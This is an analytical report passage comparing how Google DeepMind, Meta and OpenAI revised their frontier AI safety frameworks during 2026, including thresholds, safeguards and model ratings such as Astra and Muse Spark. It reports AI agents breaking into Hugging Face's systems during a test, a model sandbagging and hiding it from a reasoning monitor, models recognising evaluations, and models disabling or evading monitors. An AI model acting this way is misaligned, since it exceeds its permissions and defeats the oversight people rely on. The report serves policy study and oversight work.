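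Version 2.2 would have required much more, because its AI R&D-5 threshold was also a doubling of the pace of progress and called for ASL-4 security, a standard Anthropic had not written. Anthropic would probably have had to stop, use its escape clause or rewrite the policy under pressure. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic removed this requirement less than nine months before it would have applied. Karnofsky also has a fair argument that Anthropic might not have made the announcement if it had meant a pause, though a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things too. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

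## April 2026: Google DeepMind adds a lower level and Meta rewrites its framework

Meta published a new framework on 8 April 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its own on 17 April. Google DeepMind added a second, lower kind of threshold but kept its total at seven, unchanged since 2024. Meta kept three levels but changed the criteria for each and what the company must do when a model meets them.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

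Google DeepMind added the lower thresholds seven months after a larger revision. In version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, it dropped one of its two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for cyberattack, which had covered cheap automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. It also added a CCL for harmful manipulation and reworded the rest.

| CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
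| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | A low-resourced actor becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties | Low- to medium-resourced actors get enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattack | High-impact attacks cost a tenth as much or less | Attackers get enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research, lower | AI progress accelerates substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |
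| AI research, upper | The model fully automates AI research at a competitive cost | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that they had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The three misuse thresholds now share a measure, expected harm at a severe scale, which in principle makes them easier to compare. But Google DeepMind gave no figure for "severe", and it removed the two figures that outsiders could have checked. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25 percent for defining the risk they would tolerate, and attributed the low scores to words like "severe".

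Google DeepMind still uses attack costs when it tests for cyber risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how staff took several examples of high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step cost, and assessed how much AI could reduce it. However, the company no longer publishes the result that would count as crossing the threshold.

Google DeepMind made its misuse thresholds stricter. It now compares a model with a world that has no generative AI, so a model can't stay below a CCL merely because rivals offer the same help.

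The manipulation threshold covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. Google DeepMind called the threshold exploratory. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a similar ability, from its framework five months earlier.

Google DeepMind also changed its approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Version 3.0 kept version 2.0's two misalignment CCLs but called them illustrative. They had no recommended security level and no conditions for judging the risk acceptable.

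In their place, Google DeepMind strengthened the duties at the AI research thresholds. Flynn and colleagues reasoned that a model this capable might act without direction, and that developers would probably build it into their own work. Google DeepMind therefore required a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release. This was a sensible extension, because a developer's staff can give a dangerous research model plenty of power even if no one outside the company uses it.

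### Two Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which Google DeepMind defines as thresholds at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. There are two, and Google DeepMind may add more.

| Domain | At the TCL | At the CCL |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Low- to medium-resourced actors get enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | The same actors get enough help to add expected harm at severe scale |
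| AI research and misalignment | The model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | The model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of a research team |

Google DeepMind gave its reason for the new level in one sentence added to the September announcement, saying it helps the company "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". It did not explain why it added a TCL for weapons and misalignment but not for cyberattack and manipulation.

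The definition of the second TCL, Stealth and Situational Awareness, repeats the lower of the two illustrative misalignment levels from version 3.0 almost word for word. Google DeepMind moved that description from the category for severe harm to the category for lesser harm, and at the same time gave it binding conditions. It is odd to class a loss of human control as less than severe, but Google DeepMind seems to think of the TCL as the point where misalignment risk begins, with the severe cases arriving once models can also speed up or automate research.

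Google DeepMind removed the upper illustrative level, which covered a model that could undermine human control even while people monitored its reasoning. The only related change listed in the change log is that misalignment was folded into the AI research domain. The removal is a loss because monitoring the model's written reasoning is the only safeguard named for the Stealth TCL in version 3.1, and the deleted level marked the point where that monitoring fails. Google DeepMind's periodic risk assessments should catch such a model, but the framework no longer has a threshold that would prompt the company to look for one.

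| Domain | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 1 CCL | 1 CCL and 1 TCL |
| Cyberattack | 1 CCL | 1 CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | 1 CCL | 1 CCL |
| AI research | 2 CCLs | 2 CCLs |
| Misalignment | 2 illustrative CCLs | 1 TCL, in a domain merged with AI research |
| Total thresholds | 7 | 7 |
| Thresholds with duties | 5 | 7 |

All four versions of the framework have seven thresholds, but version 1.0 attached almost no specific duties to them and version 3.1 attaches duties to all of them.

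Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the three misuse CCLs from RAND's SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+". The added measures are meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. They may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. RAND's SL3 targets much the same attackers, so the new level may be closer to SL3 than its name suggests. The change also partly addresses the objection that a capable thief could steal a weapons model and publish it, although Google DeepMind's stated reasoning has not changed.

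### One model at the TCL and then the CCL

Suppose a model called Rowan goes through three versions. The first helps someone planning a poisoning about as much as a textbook would. The second would let a small group carry out an attack that injures a few dozen people. The third would let the same group kill thousands. Google DeepMind doesn't define "significant" or "severe" harm, so this example assumes that dozens of injuries are significant and thousands of deaths are severe.

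| | First Rowan, below the TCL | Second Rowan, at the TCL | Third Rowan, at the CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before it gets there | – | No alert threshold | An alert threshold, which leads to further analysis and a response plan |
| Safeguards against misuse | Ordinary safety work | Safeguards aimed at the dangerous ability | The same |
| Evidence that they work | None required | An assessment of the remaining risk | The same, plus a safety case |
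| Approval before outside release | Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable | A governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable | The same, and the body reviews the safety case |
| Security | Ordinary | Whatever the company judges adequate | Security Level 2+, or whatever the company judges adequate |
| Telling the government | No commitment | No commitment | The company aims to, if the danger to the public is material and unmitigated |

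Google DeepMind runs its full set of dangerous-capability tests before a model's first outside release. For later versions, staff first compare the new version's general benchmark results with those of the last version they tested in full, and may also run a light version of the dangerous-capability tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The second Rowan therefore gets a full assessment only if the quick comparison shows its improvement. Google DeepMind may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as a trial with a few trusted testers.

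When the governance body decides whether to release the second Rowan, it can consider that another company already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so releasing Rowan would add little risk. Google DeepMind thus uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but the baseline for deciding whether to release it can move as the market gets more dangerous.

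No threshold requires Google DeepMind to stop developing Rowan. The misuse safeguards apply only to outside release, and further development depends on security alone. Version 2.0 mentioned that a response plan might involve pausing development, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company policy documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both TCLs as well as the CCLs. It finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but it finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, which the lower research CCL would require.

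### The TCL and OpenAI's Medium

Like the TCLs, OpenAI's Medium level, which it deleted in April 2025, sat below the threshold for serious danger. Unlike Medium, each TCL is an operative level because it triggers a duty. A model at the TCL for weapons may not go on general release until a governance body has judged that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. A model at the Stealth TCL also needs that judgement before high-risk use inside the company, such as building security systems or automating AI research. Coggins and colleagues had asked OpenAI for safeguards that start below High, and the TCL for weapons is close to what they described.

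The duty may require little. Google DeepMind sets no standard for "acceptable" at a TCL, so its governance body could approve a model with few new safeguards. It can also clear a model at the Stealth TCL by judging it very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. A conscientious company with a weak rule can still do more than a reluctant one with a stronger rule. OpenAI, for example, responded voluntarily to o1's Medium scores.

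Medium was better than the TCL in two ways. First, OpenAI defined it in all four of its categories, while Google DeepMind left cyberattack without a TCL even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached the alert threshold there. An alert threshold is only a partial substitute, because it indicates that a model may soon reach the CCL, whereas a TCL marks harm that the model could already help to cause. Second, Medium described an ability, such as meaningfully helping an expert to create a known threat, so outsiders could argue about whether a model had it. They can't easily do that with the word "significant".

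*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, called the TCLs good practice and recommended that other companies consider something similar. It also criticised the framework for not defining the difference between significant and severe weapons risk, and for not specifying which tests would show that a model had reached the Stealth TCL, which it considered arguably the most important one to get right. These complaints seem right, and they matter more for a lower threshold than for an upper one, because someone can call a model's risk "significant" long before anyone agrees that it is severe.

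### Meta's three levels, redefined

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 Frontier AI Framework. The new framework still sorts models into three levels, separated by two thresholds.

| Level | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, now "Moderate or lower" | No significant help towards a catastrophic scenario: release | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario: deploy |
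| High | Significant help, without making a scenario possible: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment: stop | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or the old test still applies: develop with mitigations |

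Meta now assigns a risk level before mitigation, then assesses the remaining risk, which must be "moderate or lower" before release. Version 1.1 used one label for both judgements. The new arrangement resembles OpenAI's 2023 scorecard.

At the High level, both versions allow release only once mitigations bring the risk down to Moderate. The earlier version worded this as "do not release" and the new one as "deploy with mitigations".

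The change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" has a larger effect. Under Meta's definitions, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" and uniquely enables it if it is "an essential controlling factor". This eases the critics' complaint about equally capable rivals. If three companies' models can each get a small group past the same laboratory bottleneck, none is essential, but each is a material factor for a group that uses it. Meta would now rate its own model High.

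Meta also rewrote its test for whether an outcome is "net new", and the baseline is now what people could do without general-purpose AI. But it kept the old baseline in its definition of an uplift study, which is still a comparison with people who may use existing AI models. Such a study could therefore understate how dangerous a model is.

Other changes widen what the framework covers:

- Cyber 1, the outcome about breaking into an organisation, used to require a victim that followed best security practice. The victim now needs only the security that is typical for its kind. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, had thought the original cyber outcomes "very high".
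- A model used to count as frontier AI only if it exceeded the most advanced models in existence. Now it also counts if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or if it is probably as capable as a model that Meta has already found dangerous.

Meta also set out the tests behind its cyber rating, in more detail than most other frameworks do. A model is rated Moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75 percent of simple hacking puzzles in every category, given ten attempts at each. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High until it has faced harder tests. Allowing ten attempts makes the threshold easier to reach, because a model that solves a puzzle on only 13 percent of its attempts has about a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰). A model could confirm the High rating by, for example, completing a realistic attack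 on a company-sized network without setting off standard defences.

### Loss of control as a third domain

Meta's first framework covered only harm that people cause with AI. Version 2 adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which humans cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain the ability to do so. This addition takes the framework from two domains to three, from six outcomes to eight, and from eight threat scenarios to twelve.

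Meta chose two safeguards that would have to fail for many kinds of disaster to happen. It did not try to list the disasters themselves, many of which it thinks nobody can reasonably foresee. The first safeguard is the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, which Meta could lose if AI development moved faster than its testing or if models behaved differently under test. The second is the ability to monitor a model in operation, which Meta could lose if the model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

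Testing has two stages. A model reaches the checkpoint if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. It then faces harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or identifying a monitoring system and getting past it undetected. If it does well enough to contribute substantially to a scenario, further analysis determines whether the model is rated High or Critical.

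For the research test, Meta also looks at whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind's lower research CCL has nearly the same wording, but Google DeepMind has not published a way to measure it. Meta's measure requires models to saturate at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' release. Models may saturate benchmarks for other reasons, such as the benchmarks being too easy, but outsiders can at least check the dates.

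Meta's example limits on how a model behaves look weak. A model that reaches the checkpoint should score at least 40 percent on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also used, and no more than 50 percent on a test of misaligned behaviour when acting as an agent. Meta's minimum MASK score appears to allow even more lying than xAI's limit did.

### Whether Meta still promises to stop

In version 1.1, Meta promised that if a model reached Critical and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in its table of levels. In the same sentence of version 2, Meta promises only to implement the measures, and the table's entry for Critical has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

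Meta's rewritten framework still includes a conditional duty to pause. Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Until then, it presumably has to wait. "Stop" meant the same thing in version 1.1, which let development resume once Meta had adequate mitigations. Meta also notes that the security a Critical model needs, with very few people given access to the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

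The Critical tier now also includes any model that could contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still training it, whether or not Meta plans to release it. Planning a narrower deployment, the loophole Stein-Perlman had noticed, does not work for a danger that arises during development.

Still, Meta weakened the promise by letting development proceed, in the table of levels, if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". This condition is looser than the one in the text, and a company under pressure could follow it instead. Changing the default from stopping to continuing under conditions also makes it easier to treat a pause as the exception. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level, and the Chief AI Officer also approves deployment.

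Meta gave general reasons for the rewrite in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), arguing that advanced models need an approach to safety that scales with the technology. It called the new version "more rigorous", which is fair for the wider scope and clearer tests, but it did not explain why it removed "Stop". Meta promises in its framework to justify each update in the change log, yet the log lists the new wording without giving a reason for it. Stelling and colleagues had warned that without both a log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment.

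### Muse Spark

Meta first applied version 2 to Muse Spark, the model that runs its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives these ratings.

| Domain | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

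Meta rated Muse Spark High because it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute materially to one of its scenarios. The new standard may have led to the higher rating. Under version 1.1, which included existing AI models in the baseline, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little and rated it Moderate even without safeguards. On tests of the bottlenecks in making biological weapons, Muse Spark scored 50 percent and an unnamed open-source model scored 56 percent. Both scored 92 percent on operational planning.

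Instead it added refusal training, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. The protected system refused or safely answered 98 percent of the dangerous requests in a biology test called BioTIER, far above the 80 percent that Meta's framework gives as an example of an acceptable score. For requests disguised by an attacker, the framework's example is only 40 percent, so a system could meet it and still give unsafe answers to 60 percent of those requests.

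The cyber rating was easier to reach. Muse Spark solved 65 percent of the puzzles in a standard hacking benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the scenarios in a harder benchmark.

The loss-of-control rating is the least certain of the three. Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent on the test of misaligned behaviour, just under Meta's example limit of 50, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had examined. Meta followed up and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta also reported that the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task. These findings are reasonable evidence for the rating, but one of Meta's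 own scenarios is a model whose behaviour in tests doesn't predict its behaviour in use, and Meta conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could make the whole evaluation look credible.

Two later reports used the same levels. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta again could not rule out High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. By 9 July, in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), it could not rule out High for cybersecurity either. Meta released both models after judging that mitigations had reduced the risk in every domain to moderate or lower. If Meta had published only the level after mitigation, as version 1.1 of its framework would have allowed, the two models would have looked equally safe, and outsiders would not have known that a second domain had possibly reached High within three months.

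## August to December 2026: OpenAI's highest tier is reached

For more than sixteen months after OpenAI reduced its scale to High and Critical, none of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra, a new general-purpose model, Critical for cybersecurity. It released Astra two days later, and in November it released a second Critical model to a few approved customers. OpenAI has defined no tier above Critical, so a more dangerous successor to either model would get the same rating.

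### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI gave the first warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated 7 August. The night before, after several days of testing, the company had decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

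OpenAI had already paused some training for another reason, which was to secure its research systems after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

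Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That description fits the work OpenAI paused on 7 August. But the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, so the Critical threshold explains only part of the delay.

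OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model met the threshold and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### The evidence for the rating

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from long attempts to break into widely used, well-defended software. Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised only for safety, without suggesting ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents.

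Astra broke through a browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

The benchmark scores are less informative. Astra scored 100 percent on a set of known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

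Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could probably have defended a rating of High. The first route to Critical requires success against *many* hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's own expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. The second requires devising new kinds of attack, and Irregular's results make it just as hard to argue that the model did so.

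OpenAI probably faced less of the pressure that Karnofsky had described at Anthropic, because version 2 lets it release a Critical model once the safeguards are good enough. The rating delayed OpenAI by only some weeks.

### What version 2 required and what OpenAI did

| Version 2 at Critical | OpenAI's actions |
|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new security requirements and continued the rest; held the largest training run until 28 August |
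| Protect the model during development, whatever the release plans | Encrypted saved copies, isolated test systems, monitored all use of Astra with tools, and required alignment tests before staff could use it |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Trained Astra to refuse more requests, added monitoring, and limited its strongest cyber functions to approved users |
| Update the framework before having a Critical model (an expectation, with no duty attached) | Announced a rewrite, but rated and released Astra under version 2 |

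A strict reader of version 2 would have expected a complete halt. OpenAI's defence is that the duty to halt begins when a model reaches Critical, and until 1 September it had said only that it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, but version 2 has no rule for doubtful cases, so OpenAI arguably did more in August than it had to.

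OpenAI confirmed the rating only when it thought the protections were ready, so the promised halt never formally began. This is a weakness in the rule, because a company that decides when to confirm a rating can always avoid the halt this way. Anthropic's old rule for doubtful cases would have started the duty on 7 August.

OpenAI also did not publish a general Critical standard before it needed one. For Astra, it aimed to stop malicious users from getting dangerous cyber help, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These aims are sensible, but they do not specify how well the safeguards must work.

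On the first aim, OpenAI's evidence is fairly good. Even without the separate filters that check its answers, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies looked for serious ways around the safeguards and found none. OpenAI's own testers did find new ways to get help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

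The second aim depends partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, which has become harder. In one test, OpenAI told models to do badly on purpose and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time but Astra less than 11 percent of the time. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed Astra to do this, and that in ordinary tests Astra respects restrictions more than GPT-5.6 Sol does. But it concedes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it hid its abilities without being told to. Under any system of tiers, a model that does this can end up in too low a tier.

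### One rating for very different models

OpenAI's general-purpose models in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families differ in only one rating.

| Models | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High | High | Below High |

When it released the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but fell short of Critical. Outsiders therefore learned something important from the step up to Astra, but not from the next step, GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work that OpenAI released on 5 November. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

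OpenAI told Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the core software of many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166. Yet GPT-6 Cyber and Astra have the same rating, and a model that could do in one hour what took Astra 29 hours would also have that rating.

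OpenAI would still have to reduce the risk from such a model "sufficiently", which requires more as the danger grows. But there is no higher threshold at which OpenAI must stop and write a stronger standard, and no label to show the public how far the new model had gone beyond Astra.

OpenAI has no Critical model in biology, so it can still prepare for that threshold, whereas in cybersecurity it has no next threshold to prepare for. It ran four biology tests related to Critical, and Astra stayed below the warning score on each. On one, which measures how well a model predicts the effects of changes to a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a warning score of 0.60. OpenAI is also writing four threat scenarios for Critical in biology, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to discuss them.

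The self-improvement ratings do not reflect gains below the High tier. Astra fixed 78 percent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which OpenAI called a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. The score was below the one OpenAI associates with High, so Astra's rating in this category did not change.

### Grades of access

Now that OpenAI has reached the top of its capability scale, it separates safer products from more dangerous ones largely by the user's level of access. It vets security professionals through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels, Blue and Red.

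| User | Cyber help from OpenAI's models |
|---|---|
| An account that OpenAI considers higher risk | Less than the ordinary version gives, with most work that could serve attackers or defenders refused |
| An ordinary user | General security help, with large-scale searches for flaws and chained exploits blocked |
| An approved defender (Daybreak Blue) | Code review, malware analysis, and test exploits that confirm a flaw is real |
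| An approved attack tester (Daybreak Red) | Simulated attacks and tools for carrying them out; GPT-6 Cyber, at first for selected customers |

How much cyber help Astra gives depends heavily on which version a user can access. The ordinary version completed 2.4 percent of requests for test exploits, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent. But the Blue version fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests on a broader test of advanced cyber requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rates only High, answered 95 percent of advanced requests in what appears to be the same test, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Someone using GPT-5.6-Cyber could therefore get far more help with dangerous requests than most users of Astra, which is rated Critical.

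There is nothing wrong with this in principle, because a rating describes the model and an access rule describes what a particular person can get from it. Restricting individual users also sacrifices fewer of the model's benefits than withholding it from everyone. Other developers have similar arrangements. Shao reports that Anthropic gives vetted users abilities that its public models might block, and that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions.

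Access rules can still fail if someone steals an approved user's account or an approved user goes beyond the agreed work, and OpenAI lists both among the risks it plans for. The rules also don't protect against a model that acts harmfully on its own.

Astra's safeguards also restrict legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might wrongly slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to security. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced defensive work.

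It is also harder to hold OpenAI to access levels than to capability levels. Version 2 sets out what happens when a model reaches Critical, but it lets OpenAI judge whether the approved users are trustworthy enough. OpenAI could give ten times as many users access to GPT-6 Cyber without the model's rating changing.

### Why OpenAI is rewriting the framework

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, citing the Hugging Face incident, early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It wants the new version to bring monitoring, alignment and security together "across training and deployment", and to reflect future models and the settings in which they work.

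These reasons concern where safeguards apply, not the number of levels. Under version 2, OpenAI promised safeguards throughout development only for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model to get that rating, so the agents behind the Hugging Face incident were running on a model OpenAI had not rated Critical.

Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general problem with tying safeguards to capability, because a developer that misjudges a model's capability also chooses the wrong safeguards.

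OpenAI has already filled part of the gap with a monitoring rule outside the framework. For any model "of Sol capability or higher", it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated High, so the threshold falls within the High tier, and a weaker model with the same rating could be exempt. If levels are counted by the duties they impose, OpenAI's internal rules have more levels than its published framework.

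The computing that monitoring requires helps to explain why OpenAI set a threshold for it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which is a lot for models that pose little danger.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 6 December 2026, and it did not say how many levels there would be when it announced the rewrite. In November, it still used the Critical tier for GPT-6 Cyber. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is a separate document that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

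### Add a level, redefine Critical or drop levels

Mowshowitz asked about a level above Critical in 2023. Adding one would give OpenAI a next threshold to prepare for in cybersecurity, as it has in biology. It would also help OpenAI comply with the EU code's rule about an unreached tier.

OpenAI could base its definition of the new level on its existing threat scenarios for Astra, which include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used systems, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The level could begin when a model can do one of these things without human help. Progress on Irregular's seven unsolved challenges could provide an early warning.

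Deciding what the new level should require is harder, because Critical already calls for a halt until protections are ready. To be useful, the level would need a stricter requirement, such as approval by someone outside the company or a ban on any outside release. Models might also reach it quickly. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical.

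OpenAI could instead raise the bar for Critical so that Astra falls back to High. Irregular's results give this some support, and a Critical label means less if OpenAI sells the model to the public within days of applying the label. But outsiders would see OpenAI move a threshold just after a model had met it, which is what critics accused Anthropic of doing. Models like Astra would also lose their guaranteed protection during development unless OpenAI extended that protection to High. Extending it would be worthwhile anyway, given the Hugging Face incident, and would partly provide the lower trigger for safeguards that Coggins and colleagues wanted in 2025.

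The remaining option is to abandon fixed levels and fit safeguards to each model, as Anthropic largely has for its future models. OpenAI's August rules partly do this, because OpenAI adapts them to a model's abilities, its environment and the level of risk. Protections could then keep increasing beyond the last named level, but they would depend entirely on OpenAI's judgement of what is "sufficient", a word Stein-Perlman already found too vague.

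Fixed levels written in advance also gave OpenAI an obvious moment to tell the public about Astra in August. It did so before release, within a day of deciding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI judged that it met its requirements for Astra in under four weeks, so it has less reason than Anthropic had to give them up.
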